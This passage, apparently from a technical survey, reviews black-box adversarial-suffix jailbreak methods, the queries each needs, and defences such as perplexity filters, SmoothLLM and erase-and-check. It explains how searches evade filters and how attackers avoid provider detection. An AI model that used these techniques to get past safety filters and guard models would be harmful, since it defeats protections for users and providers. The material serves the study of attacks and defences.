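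An attacker can avoid most queries by finding a suffix on an open model and trying it on the hidden one. This takes one query per attempt, but it fails if the suffix doesn't transfer. The attacker can instead search directly on the hidden model, for which published query counts range from about 5 to 800,000.

### Searching by trial and error

Without gradients, an attacker can't tell in advance which tokens are promising. The attacker repeatedly changes the suffix, sends the new request, scores the result, and keeps the change if the score improved. How fast this works depends largely on what the interface returns, which may be only text or may include the probabilities of the most likely next tokens.

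In the invented search for a poem about rain, the first step raised the probability of the target response from 1 in 8,100 to 1 in 1,300. An attacker who can see probabilities can measure that improvement in a few queries. An attacker who sees only text will almost certainly get a refusal before and after the change. After it, they would need about 1,300 queries on average to see one compliant reply, and would never see one if the software always picks the most probable token.

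Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used random search, the simplest kind of search with visible probabilities. Each step randomly replaced a few neighbouring tokens in a 25-token suffix and kept the change if it made "Sure" more probable as the first token of the reply. A run could last 10,000 steps, with up to ten restarts, so the limit was about 100,000 queries per request, although one run was usually enough.

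In addition to the search, the researchers wrote a long set of instructions to go around each request. With the instructions alone, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied every time, according to GPT-4 as the judge. On GPT-4 Turbo, the instructions alone succeeded on 28% of requests, and adding the search raised this to 96%. On Llama-2-7B, the success rate was 0% with the instructions alone and 50% with the search, and it reached 100% only when each search started from a suffix that already worked on an easier request. With such a start, most requests to Llama-3-8B took fewer than 200 steps, and under 10% took as many as 4,000. A query count for one request therefore excludes the work of finding the instructions and the starting suffix.

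Noise in the returned probabilities also increases the number of queries needed. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same request 1,000 times, with settings that should remove randomness, and the probabilities still varied. This variation can make a useless change look like an improvement. It made their search less effective, though the search still mostly succeeded.

### A local model to choose the candidates

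PAL, the method of Sitawarin and colleagues, saves queries by doing part of the search on an open model. It computes gradients on a local copy of Vicuna-7B, uses them to propose 128 candidate suffixes, and tests these on Vicuna. It sends only the best 32 to the hidden model and keeps the one that does best there. Probe sampling uses a small model in a similar way, but to save computation rather than queries.

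If the interface gives probabilities only for the next token, scoring one candidate suffix may take a separate query for each token of the target response. Targets in AdvBench average about 18 tokens. PAL therefore drops a candidate as soon as the hidden model would choose a token that differs from the target, so weak candidates take very few queries.

With a limit of 25,000 queries, PAL succeeded on 48% of requests to Llama-2-7B, whose weights the researchers treated as hidden. Choosing candidates at random, without the local model, succeeded on 26%. On the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, PAL succeeded on 78% of requests, or 84% when the program also kept training Vicuna on GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies.

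It isn't clear why the local model helps. Without the extra training, the loss on Vicuna tended to rise as the loss on the hidden model fell, though the two should fall together if Vicuna is a good guide. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the two losses move together for ordinary candidates and diverge only for the very best ones.

PAL's successful searches on that version of GPT-3.5 Turbo took 1,700 queries on average without the extra training, and half of them took 1,100 or fewer. These figures leave out the failed searches, which each used all 25,000 queries allowed. Including them raises the average to about 8,800 queries per success.

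### Working from text alone

Jawad, Chenik and Brunel (2024), in *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA*, replaced the missing probabilities with a classifier on the attacker's machine. The classifier scores the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 1. A small neural network learns from the scores so far which suffixes are likely to score highly, and the program sends only the most promising ones to the hidden model.

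Success rose with the number of queries, but less and less:

| Query limit | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 50% | 66% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 62% | 80% | 32% |
| 20,000 | 20% | 76% | 90% | 42% |
| 30,000 | 24% | 84% | 92% | 44% |

The replies in these tests were random, so one harmful reply is weak evidence that a suffix works. Jawad and colleagues tried each finalist suffix 30 times and counted a request as a success if the best suffix worked in at least 20% of trials. They applied the same rule to universal suffixes, which they optimised on 20 requests and tested on 50 others. These suffixes succeeded on 92% of the new requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 68% for GPT-4 Turbo and 25% for Llama-2. They call this a one-query jailbreak because the attacker needs no further search. But a suffix can pass the test by working only one time in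 five, so the attacker may have to send the request several times.

Text-only search should need more queries than search with probabilities, but the evidence for this is weaker than the argument. At 25,000 queries, QROA, which sees only text, succeeded on 24% of requests to Llama-2. Sitawarin and colleagues got almost the same rate, 26%, using random candidates with visible probabilities. The two rates are hard to compare because Sitawarin and colleagues set a lower bar, counting a search as successful if it produced even one harmful reply, while QROA was tested with random replies, which made the models easier to attack.

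Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) provide a better comparison in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, because they tested both kinds of search on the same requests with the same starting templates. They limited their text-only method to 200 queries.

| Model | Template alone | Search with probabilities | Text-only search | Mean queries, text-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
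| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | – | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | – | 40% | 79.3 |

The Claude models have gaps because Anthropic's interface returns no probabilities. On GPT-4.1 mini, the search that used probabilities did much worse than the text-only search. Zhang and colleagues suggest that optimizing so directly for the reply "Sure" triggers the model's defences. Hiding probabilities is therefore a weaker protection than the poem example implies, at least against an attacker who starts with a template made for the model. However, the text-only method didn't work on GPT-4o mini, where it got no usable feedback.

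The mean of 79.3 queries for Claude Sonnet 4 must also exclude failed searches. If 60% of the searches failed after using all 200 queries, they alone would bring the mean to 120. If these failures are counted, an attacker would need about 380 queries per success.

An attacker may get even less feedback and see only whether a guard model has blocked a request. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated search with only this information took about 660,000 queries to get past the guard models on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 800,000 for the one that checks requests to GPT-5. These are the highest counts here, but poor feedback only partly explains them, because guard models are also harder targets than the chat models in the other studies.

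### A model that answers in probabilities

Jev, released by the company TypeSafe in 2026, is a "typed decision model". A developer gives it a question and a list of permitted answers, and it returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Applications use it for tasks such as sorting documents or checking whether an AI agent's actions are safe. An attacker who can query it gets probabilities every time, because they are its normal output.

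In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) looked for suffixes that make Jev change a correct "yes" to "no". A typical question was whether a news text was about sports. The suffix could not contain words such as "team" or "league", so that the correct answer stayed the same. Their program kept the 16 best suffixes found so far and made new ones by adding, removing, swapping and combining words.

Each search could use up to 2,000 queries on one document. For an email, using all 2,000 took about two minutes and cost about $0.10. The searches changed the answer for 58 of 180 documents (32%) across nine sets. Half of the successes took more than 1,380 queries, and the success rate was still rising when the searches stopped, so a larger limit would have produced more successes.

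In a small test on three emails, random changes without feedback never raised the probability of the wrong answer above 7%. The full search, which used feedback, changed the answer for one email and reached 48% on the other two. The starting text also mattered. After the first email searches, the researchers wrote new starting texts that resembled the suffixes those searches had found. The best one led to success on all three emails they tried it on, after 193, 257 and 513 queries. All the searches on the nine document sets began from that text, so their limit of 2,000 queries doesn't include those used to find it.

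Jev's answers are noisy too. Repeating a request typically changed the probability by 3 or 4 percentage points, enough for a weak suffix to cross the 50% line by luck. The program therefore repeated the query three times after each apparent success and accepted the suffix only if at least two repeats agreed. In a later check with ten new queries per document, 50 of the 58 suffixes still worked at least six times.

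Liu and colleagues limited each search for a universal suffix to 5,000 candidates. The program scored each candidate on ten documents, with one query per document, so a search could take about 50,000 queries, as many as 25 separate searches. The attacker can then use the suffix on any number of new documents without searching again. The universal suffixes, one for each set, changed the answer for 43% of documents not used in the search, compared with 32% for separate searches.

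### Why success rates at different limits don't compare

*SALSA* (2026) describes a program that learns from suffixes found on three open models and then generates new ones. Its suffixes succeeded on 5% of requests to Llama-2-13B with one try per request, 48% with 15 tries, 84% with 50, and 96% with 100. The attack was the same in each case. Extra tries alone can explain most of the difference in success rate, as in the comparison of GCG, scored on one reply, with a rival scored on the best of 392.

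More attempts don't always make an attack more successful. Andriushchenko and colleagues could not see Claude's probabilities, so they tried suffixes from GPT-4 Turbo on it. In one version of the test, success on Claude 3 Haiku rose from 4% with one attempt to 30% with 10 and 52% with 100, but success on Claude 3 Opus stayed at zero.

The next table shows the limits behind the main results. The 2024 results are history, since developers have replaced most of those models.

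| Year | Study | Feedback | Query limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (history) | Andriushchenko and colleagues | Token probabilities | About 100,000 | Llama-2-7B 100%, GPT-4 Turbo 96%, GPT-4o 100% |
| 2024 (history) | Sitawarin and colleagues, PAL | Token probabilities | 25,000 | Llama-2-7B 48%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 84% |
| 2024 (history) | Jawad and colleagues, QROA | Text | 25,000 | Llama-2-7B 24%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 90%, GPT-4o mini 42% |
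| 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | Text | 200 | GPT-4.1 mini 98%, Claude Sonnet 4 40% |
| 2026 | Davies and colleagues | Blocked or not | 660,000 and 800,000 used | Got past the guard models of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |
| 2026 | Liu and colleagues, one document | Answer probabilities | 2,000 | Jev 32% |
| 2026 | Liu and colleagues, universal | Answer probabilities | About 50,000 | Jev 43% |

The studies differ in their limits, models, starting texts and definitions of success, so the table is not a ranking of methods. A brief search found no query counts for general chat models newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though some may exist.

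### Whether queries are the real limit

*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that existing black-box methods waste queries on changes that have little to do with why a model refuses, which makes them "impractical under tight query budgets". How much this matters depends on whether attackers actually face tight budgets.

Money rarely limits the number of queries. When PAL used all its 25,000 queries on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the queries cost $1.45 and renting a chip to run Vicuna cost $2.15. Sitawarin and colleagues compared this with Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method in which one language model rewrites requests to get past another. A full run of that method sent 92 queries to the hidden model but cost more, at $5.34, of which $4.21 paid for GPT-4 to judge the results. The 660,000 queries against the guard models on Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $330, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

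The tighter limit is how many queries a provider will tolerate. Davies and colleagues used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they say an ordinary account would probably have lost access after so many blocked requests. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but the provider might notice that too. Query counts therefore matter most for attacks on closely watched systems. On GPT-4.1 mini, an average successful search needed about five queries, which would give a provider very little to notice.

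## Detecting suffixes by their improbable text

A provider can examine the text of each request even when an attack takes too few queries to stand out. GCG's suffixes are usually jumbled text, and the provider can use a language model to measure how improbable they are. A filter that blocks prompts above some level of improbability is one of the simplest defences against adversarial suffixes, and researchers tried it within months of GCG's publication.

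### How perplexity works

The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens))

The formula averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to the n tokens of the text, then takes the exponential to undo the logarithm. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Dividing by n keeps long texts from scoring high just because they are long.

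A chat model already calculates these probabilities when it processes a prompt, so the score adds almost no computation. A provider can also use a separate model, which takes one extra run per prompt.

GCG suffixes have high perplexity because GCG's loss depends only on the probability of the target response. If a string of brackets raises that probability slightly more than an English word does, the search keeps the brackets. In *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, Wang and Qi (2025) changed the loss to concentrate on the hardest tokens of the target, such as "Sure", and to discourage the word "I", which most refusals contain. Their suffixes had slightly lower perplexity than GCG's because they consisted largely of words such as "Step" and "Title". Perplexity filters could still catch both kinds, since neither loss rewarded fluency.

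Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas proposed a perplexity filter in 2023. They found that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000 (cited in Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, *Breaking the Assumptions*, 2026). Because some harmless prompts also score that high, they added a small classifier that uses both perplexity and prompt length.

Prompt length matters because perplexity depends on an average over all the tokens in the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary tokens have an average negative log-probability of 3 and the 20 tokens of a suffix average 9. The more ordinary text surrounds the suffix, the less the suffix raises the prompt's average.

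| Text measured | Average negative log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text alone | 3.0 | 20 |
| 30 ordinary tokens and the suffix | 5.4 | 221 |
| 400 ordinary tokens and the suffix | 3.29 | 27 |
| Ten tokens from inside the suffix | 9.0 | 8,103 |

The same suffix makes the perplexity of the short prompt 11 times that of ordinary text but barely raises the perplexity of the long one. A windowed filter avoids this problem by computing the perplexity of short stretches, often ten tokens, and judging the prompt by its most improbable stretch. Adding ordinary text elsewhere in the prompt then does not change the perplexity of the stretch that contains the suffix.

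The windows can be separate blocks, as in the filter that Jain and colleagues tested in 2023, or they can overlap. In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) moved the window forward one token at a time. Overlapping windows help detect short suffixes. A ten-token suffix might be split evenly between two separate blocks, and with the numbers above, each block would have a perplexity of only about 400. A sliding window eventually covers the suffix exactly, and the perplexity there is 8,103.

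### What the filters caught

For their 2023 test, Jain and colleagues optimised 20-token GCG suffixes on two open models together. They tried the suffixes on five models of about 7 billion parameters, with success rates from 4% to 96% when no filter was used. For each model, they set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix. The filter would therefore let every plain harmful request through, leaving the model's safety training to handle it.

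Both kinds of filter caught every suffix, except that the whole-prompt filter missed about 1% of those sent to one model, ChatGLM.

The filters also blocked many harmless prompts. Jain and colleagues ran them on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a set used to compare chat models. On average, the whole-prompt filter blocked about 6% of these and the windowed filter about 9%. The rates varied widely between models, and the windowed filter blocked 16% for Guanaco. They called blocking one harmless prompt in ten "untenable" and suggested giving prompts with high scores further checks instead of refusing them.

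Basing the threshold on AdvBench probably caused many of these errors. AdvBench requests are short, plain English sentences, while real prompts include names, lists, computer code and typing mistakes, which are improbable but not suspicious. The threshold is therefore too strict for ordinary use.

Mura and colleagues instead based their threshold on harmless prompts. They collected 600 from three public datasets and set the threshold so that the filter blocked only 0.5% of them. They computed perplexity with a separate model, a version of Llama-3-8B. They then ran several attacks against 13 models, using 159 HarmBench requests, and judged success with the HarmBench classifier. The table shows the attacks' success rates, in per cent, on four of the models before and after filtering.

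| Attack | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-13B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 79.9 → 0 | 32.7 → 0 | 89.9 → 0 | 40.3 → 0 |
| Long instructions plus a suffix | 88.1 → 0 | 57.9 → 0 | 84.9 → 3.1 | 94.3 → 2.5 |
| AutoDAN | 94.3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 89.3 → 0 | 78.6 → 0 |
| LatentBreak | 75.5 → 71.1 | 10.7 → 8.2 | 74.8 → 66.7 | 54.7 → 54.1 |

The filter cut GCG's success rate to zero on all 13 models. On five of them the rate was already below 2% without the filter, so the other eight are a better test. The second row shows the random-search attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which surrounds the request with a long set of instructions. Its success rate never exceeded 3.1% after filtering. The filter also cut the success rate of GBDA, an older suffix method, to zero on 12 models, but on Llama-3.2-3B the rate only fell from 8.2% to 7.6%.

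The filter did much better here than in the 2023 result. Even with a threshold loose enough to pass 99.5% of the harmless prompts, it stopped practically every suffix, so GCG's output must be much less probable than ordinary text. However, the attacks were not designed to avoid the filter.

AutoDAN starts from handwritten jailbreak prompts and evolves them by swapping and rewording sentences, rather than adding a suffix. The resulting text was fairly readable and had a low average perplexity, but it still contained at least one stretch improbable enough to trigger the windowed filter.

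LatentBreak, which Mura and colleagues designed to get past such filters, doesn't add a suffix either. It replaces individual words of the request with near-synonyms. It keeps a replacement if the change moves the target model's activations closer to their average on harmless requests and a second model rates the meaning as unchanged. The filter had little effect on the attack's success rate. However, LatentBreak is weak against Llama-2 and needs white-box access to read the activations.

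### False alarms at scale

When attacks are rare, even a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.5% flags far more harmless prompts than attacks. Suppose that 1 prompt in 100,000 contains an adversarial suffix and that the filter catches every one. Out of 10 million prompts, it would flag all 100 attacks and about 50,000 harmless prompts, which is about 500 false alarms for each attack. At the 9% rate of the 2023 windowed filter, there would be about 9,000 false alarms for each attack.

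To have only one false alarm per attack, the filter would need a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Tests so far have been too small to show whether any filter achieves this. In a sample of 600 harmless prompts, 0.5% is three prompts, and the true rate on new prompts of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.5%. A provider would need to run about 300,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to be reasonably sure of a rate as low as 0.001%.

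The arithmetic makes blocking every flagged prompt unattractive, but the filter has other uses. For example, a provider can send flagged prompts to a slower check, such as a guard model. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the second check handles only 1 prompt in 200, so it can use much more compute per prompt than a check that runs on all of them.

Jain and colleagues also suggested using the filter to help identify malicious users. This should work best against attackers who search directly on the hidden model, because they send thousands of improbable prompts. An ordinary user who sends 200 prompts a month would set off about one false alarm in that time. But someone who pastes in error logs or chemical names all day could set off the filter as often as an attacker, so the provider would still have to check the content of the flagged prompts.

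### When the search also rewards fluency

An attacker who knows about the filter can try to make the suffix more readable. The obvious way is to add a second term to the loss:

loss = (1 − α) × target loss + α × fluency loss

The target loss is the one GCG normally uses. The fluency loss is low when a language model assigns the prompt a high probability, and the weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the fluency loss counts.

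The two terms usually favour different suffixes. In an invented example, one candidate has a target loss of 1, so the model opens with the target 37% of the time, but its fluency loss is 9. Another has a fluency loss of 4 but a target loss of 5, so the target appears less than 1% of the time. With α = 0.2, the totals are 2.6 and 4.8, and the search keeps the first candidate, which the filter will catch. With α = 0.6, the totals are 5.8 and 4.4, and the search keeps the second, which passes the filter more easily but rarely works.

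No choice of weight solves this problem unless the search finds a candidate that scores well on both terms. GCG is badly suited to finding one because it changes one token at a time. Turning one sensible sentence into another usually takes several changes, and the fluency term penalizes most of the versions in between because they are nonsense.

Jain and colleagues tried this kind of attack in 2023 on 100 AdvBench requests. As they gave fluency more weight, the success rate soon fell below that of the same requests with no suffix. At the largest weight before the attack became useless, almost all of the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At the best suffix length they tried, 52% of the attacks succeeded and 32% passed the windowed filter. An attack has to do both, so at most 32% would have worked against a model with that filter.

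They concluded that the filter worked even against an attacker who knew all about it, at least "with currently available optimizers". They contrasted this with image recognition, where attackers had usually defeated such detectors.

### Diluting the suffix

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* showed in 2024 that an attacker could defeat a whole-prompt filter without making the suffix more fluent. The study used three models trained never to write the word "purple" and a filter that blocked any prompt with a higher perplexity than all the natural test questions. With both defenses in place, none of the models wrote the word when attacked with ordinary GCG suffixes.

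The researchers then added a passage of simple, predictable prose to the prompt, which lowered the average just as the 400 ordinary tokens did in the example above. The defence now prevented the word in 0% of tests on one model, 7% on Vicuna and 24% on Llama-2. Changing the threshold could not have helped, because nearly all the attack prompts had a lower perplexity than any of the natural questions.

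The researchers measured perplexity only as an average over the whole prompt, so the study goes too far in concluding that no classifier based on perplexity or length could stop this attack. The suffix was as improbable as before, and a window placed over it would have given a high score. Later results from Mura and colleagues support this, because the sliding window stopped nearly all of the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which also buries its suffix in a long, readable text.

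The Purple Problem did show that a filter's record against attackers who ignore it is a poor guide to how it will do against one who tries to evade it. The defence had a perfect score until someone made a small effort to get around it.

### Searching only among readable prompts

*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the conflict between fluency and attack success by changing how the search proposes tokens. GCG proposes them using the gradient, without regard to grammar. Greedy Coordinate Diffusion (GCD) uses a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text from the words on both sides, whereas an ordinary language model only continues a text from left to right.

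1. The search begins with a prompt in which every position is blank.
2. At each step, it picks some positions and asks the diffusion model which tokens would fit there.
3. It builds a batch of candidate prompts, each with one of these tokens in place, and has the diffusion model fill in any remaining blanks provisionally, so that the target model has a complete text to read.
4. It computes the loss of each candidate, including a fluency term, and keeps the token that gave the lowest.

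The last step is as greedy as GCG's, but the candidates are mostly plausible text, so the search can move from one readable prompt to another without passing through nonsense. It also needs no gradients, only the probabilities that the target model assigns to its replies.

Turbal and colleagues tested the method on 48 JailbreakBench requests, allowing up to an hour of computation for each, and judged the results with the HarmBench classifier. Their filter measured the perplexity of the whole prompt. For each model, they set the threshold to block the most improbable 10% of 5,000 real opening messages from users. The table gives success rates in per cent before and after filtering.

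| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0 → 0 | 68.8 → 0 | 77.1 → 0 | 4.2 → 0 |
| AutoDAN | 0 → 0 | 91.7 → 91.7 | 95.8 → 95.8 | 0 → 0 |
| GCD | 85.4 → 85.4 | 97.9 → 97.9 | 100 → 100 | 70.8 → 70.8 |

The filter had no effect on GCD. GCD prompts had an average perplexity of 44 to 105, depending on the model, while the thresholds ranged from 245 to 536, so even a much stricter filter could have missed the average GCD prompt. Even at these thresholds, if 1 prompt in 100,000 were an attack, the filter would produce about 10,000 false alarms for each attack.

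The high thresholds also show how improbable real messages can be. The short prompt in the invented example, with a perplexity of 221, would have fallen below the threshold on all four models. GCG's real suffixes are evidently more improbable than the invented one, since all of its successful attacks exceeded the thresholds.

Without the fluency term, the average perplexity on Llama-3-8B rose from 78 to 949 and success after filtering fell from 85% to 17%, so the diffusion model's suggestions alone were not enough to keep the text probable. Turbal and colleagues don't report the success rate before filtering when the term is removed, so we don't know how much the term itself lowers it. It can't have lowered the rate on Mistral-7B, where every attack succeeded with the term in place.

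The comparison between GCD and GCG is somewhat unfair to GCG. The researchers stored the target models' weights at reduced precision to save memory, which seems to have greatly lowered GCG's success rate. On Llama-3-8B at normal precision, it was 25% instead of zero. GCD also chose its final prompt from a pool of at least eight candidates, using other models to score the replies. Neither point affects the comparison of each attack before and after filtering, which cut GCG's success rate to zero and left GCD's unchanged.

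Together with the 2023 test, these results suggest that the conflict between fluency and success came largely from how GCG searches. A search that proposes readable text can find readable prompts that make a model comply, in 5 to 37 minutes on average. But GCD had an easier task than a suffix search, because it writes an entire prompt of 80 tokens, while an adversarial suffix has to work in perhaps 20 tokens added to an unchanged request. LatentBreak also rewrites the request, so neither result shows that a short suffix can be both readable and effective against a well-trained model.

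Turbal and colleagues didn't test a windowed filter, so it is also unclear whether GCD would get past one. AutoDAN's results are a reason not to assume that it would. The whole-prompt filter stopped none of the successful AutoDAN attacks, while the sliding window of Mura and colleagues stopped all of them, even though it blocked far fewer harmless prompts. An average of 44 to 105 still allows for a few very improbable stretches. But GCD looks for tokens that fit the words around them, so its prompts may contain fewer such stretches than AutoDAN's.

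### Attacks with no improbable text

People write many jailbreaks by hand, as role-play, invented characters or hypothetical scenarios in ordinary prose. In their 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues tested six defences, including a perplexity filter with a ten-token sliding window, against 100 such prompts from more than 40 public sources. They used six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters.

The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, including the 346 in which the attack had succeeded. Pratap and colleagues report that the prompts were at least as probable as harmless ones, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also block most normal use.

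The 3,000 records come from the same 100 prompts, each counted for six models and five thresholds, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 separate prompts would be. None of the prompts contained an optimised suffix, so the audit doesn't contradict the earlier tests in which the filter caught almost all such suffixes. The audit also included no harmless prompts, so it gives no new estimate of the false-alarm rate.

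The result is still what one would expect, because perplexity measures how a prompt is worded and takes no account of what it asks for. Mura and colleagues' filter also let through nearly all the plain harmful requests, since a harmful question in good English is not improbable text. Alon and Kamfonas had said from the start that their method would not catch jailbreaks written by people. A perplexity filter, preferably with a window, can therefore protect a model against suffixes like GCG's, but an attacker who can write or generate fluent prompts has no reason to use such a suffix.

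## Detecting suffixes by other signs

Besides measuring perplexity, a defence can test whether a prompt still works after small changes, or whether removing the end of the prompt reveals a harmful request. A provider can also check the model's reply, the model's activations, or the pattern of incoming queries.

### Changing a few characters

GCG chooses each token of a suffix for its effect in combination with all the others, so a few typos often make the suffix fail. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) bases a defence on this fragility.

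1. The program makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. It can insert new characters, replace scattered ones or overwrite one continuous stretch.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. A judge labels each reply as harmful or harmless, and the program takes a majority vote.
4. The user receives one of the replies from the winning side.

Suppose each changed copy disables the suffix with probability 0.8, independently of the others. With five copies, the defence works if at least three of them disable it:

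10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94

Voting helps only if most copies disable the suffix. If each copy had a 0.4 probability of disabling it, a majority of five would succeed 32% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy.

The calculation also fails if some suffixes survive changes better than others, because the program changes each copy independently but every copy contains the same suffix. Suppose 80% of suffixes stop working after any change and the other 20% survive every change. The chance that a change disables a randomly chosen suffix is still 0.8, but the vote stops only 80% of attacks, however many copies the program makes.

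With no defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama-2. SmoothLLM cut both rates below 1% when it used eight or more copies of each prompt with some characters replaced. The model has to answer every copy, so eight copies take about eight times as much computation. SmoothLLM has no false-positive rate in the usual sense, because its vote doesn't block harmless prompts, but the changed characters make the answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama-2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

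Robey and colleagues also optimised suffixes against an approximation of their defence, and these did no better than ordinary ones. That is encouraging, but they tested only one such attack and designed it themselves.

They calculated a guaranteed success rate too, on the assumption that a suffix never works once a certain number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that GCG's success declines gradually instead. For replaced characters on Llama-2, it roughly followed

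success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

where k is the number of changed characters. This gives 4.4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%. They therefore offer a weaker guarantee, which allows a suffix a small probability of surviving k changes.

They estimate that probability by averaging over many suffixes, which hides the problem described above. An average of 4.4% could mean that every suffix works on 4.4% of its copies, and the vote would almost always stop it. It could also mean that 4.4% of suffixes work on every copy, and the vote would never stop those.

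Fluent jailbreaks written by people aren't fragile in this way, because a role-play scenario still makes sense with a few typing errors. When Pratap and colleagues ran SmoothLLM on their 100 handwritten prompts, the prompts' average success rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.3% without the defence.

### Erasing the end of the prompt

Erase-and-check, which Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, uses a separate classifier that recognises harmful requests. The classifier checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a set limit. A limit of 20 tokens takes 21 checks. If the classifier flags any version, the defence flags the prompt.

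In the earlier invented example, the model refused to write poems and the suffix was "! ! begin". After removing three tokens, the program would reach "Write a poem about rain" and the classifier would flag it. If the classifier flags a bare request, erase-and-check is guaranteed to flag the same request with any suffix of up to 20 tokens, because one of the shortened prompts is the bare request. The guarantee holds regardless of how the attacker found the suffix or how fluent it is.

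The guarantee depends on how well the classifier recognises harmful requests. Llama-2, instructed to act as the classifier, recognised 92% of AdvBench requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, recognised all 120 in its test. Its training requests also came from AdvBench, so the perfect score may not hold for requests worded differently.

The guarantee doesn't cover suffixes longer than 20 tokens or tokens placed before the request. Extending the method to blocks of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt would require about 1,800 checks.

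With a limit of 20, the defence wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless prompts with Llama-2 and 2% with DistilBERT. Every extra check is another chance of a false alarm, and a shortened prompt can look more harmful than the original, as when "How do I kill a frozen program?" is cut to "How do I kill". ChatGPT generated the harmless prompts, so the rates may be higher on real users' messages.

A faster version checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts but gives no guarantee. Kumar and colleagues tested it on requests with GCG suffixes optimised to fool the DistilBERT classifier. Given only the full prompt, the classifier missed every request with a 20-token suffix. The faster version caught over 90% of them, in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. A 30% sample usually leaves out the bare request, so removing only part of a suffix must often be enough to make it fail. However, these suffixes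 targeted only the classifier, and an attacker could also optimise against the shortened prompts.

Erasing tokens had no effect on handwritten jailbreaks, which have no suffix to remove. Pratap and colleagues measured the same average success rate, 13.2%, whether the program erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

### Deleting the suffix

In *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) trained a classifier to recognise the suffix itself. One small model splits the prompt into sentence-like segments, and a second labels each segment as ordinary text or part of a suffix. The filter deletes the suffix segments and passes the rest to the chat model, which can then refuse the request. The two small models have 387 million parameters together and read each prompt once, so the filter takes far less computation than SmoothLLM.

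The table shows attack success rates in per cent. An attack counted as successful if any of 20 suffixes worked.

| Model | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 81.1 | 1.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, newer suffix generator | 93.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4, newer suffix generator | 18.4 | 3.9 |

According to the paper's summary, the filter reduces the attack's success rate to below 4%, but the rate on GPT-3.5 is four times that. In one failure, the filter left two ordinary words of the suffix in place, which were enough to make GPT-3.5 comply.

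In a test on separate segments, the classifier scored 98.4% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed suffixes and false alarms. The test suffixes came from the same collection as the training suffixes, so the score is little evidence of how well the classifier detects new kinds. Khachaturov and Mullins give no false-positive rate for whole harmless prompts, but they report that the filter's effect on accuracy in standard language tests ranged from a 0.8% gain to a 5.1% loss. The larger losses suggest that the filter sometimes deletes parts of harmless prompts.

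They also tested two kinds of attack designed to get past perplexity filters. On GPT-3.5, the filter cut one attack's success rate from 80% to 18% and the other's from 78% to 16%. Neither attack targeted this filter, so it is unclear how well the filter would work against an attacker who knew about it.

### Reading the request or the reply

A guard model can check the request before the chat model sees it, check the finished reply, or do both. Each check takes one run of the guard model.

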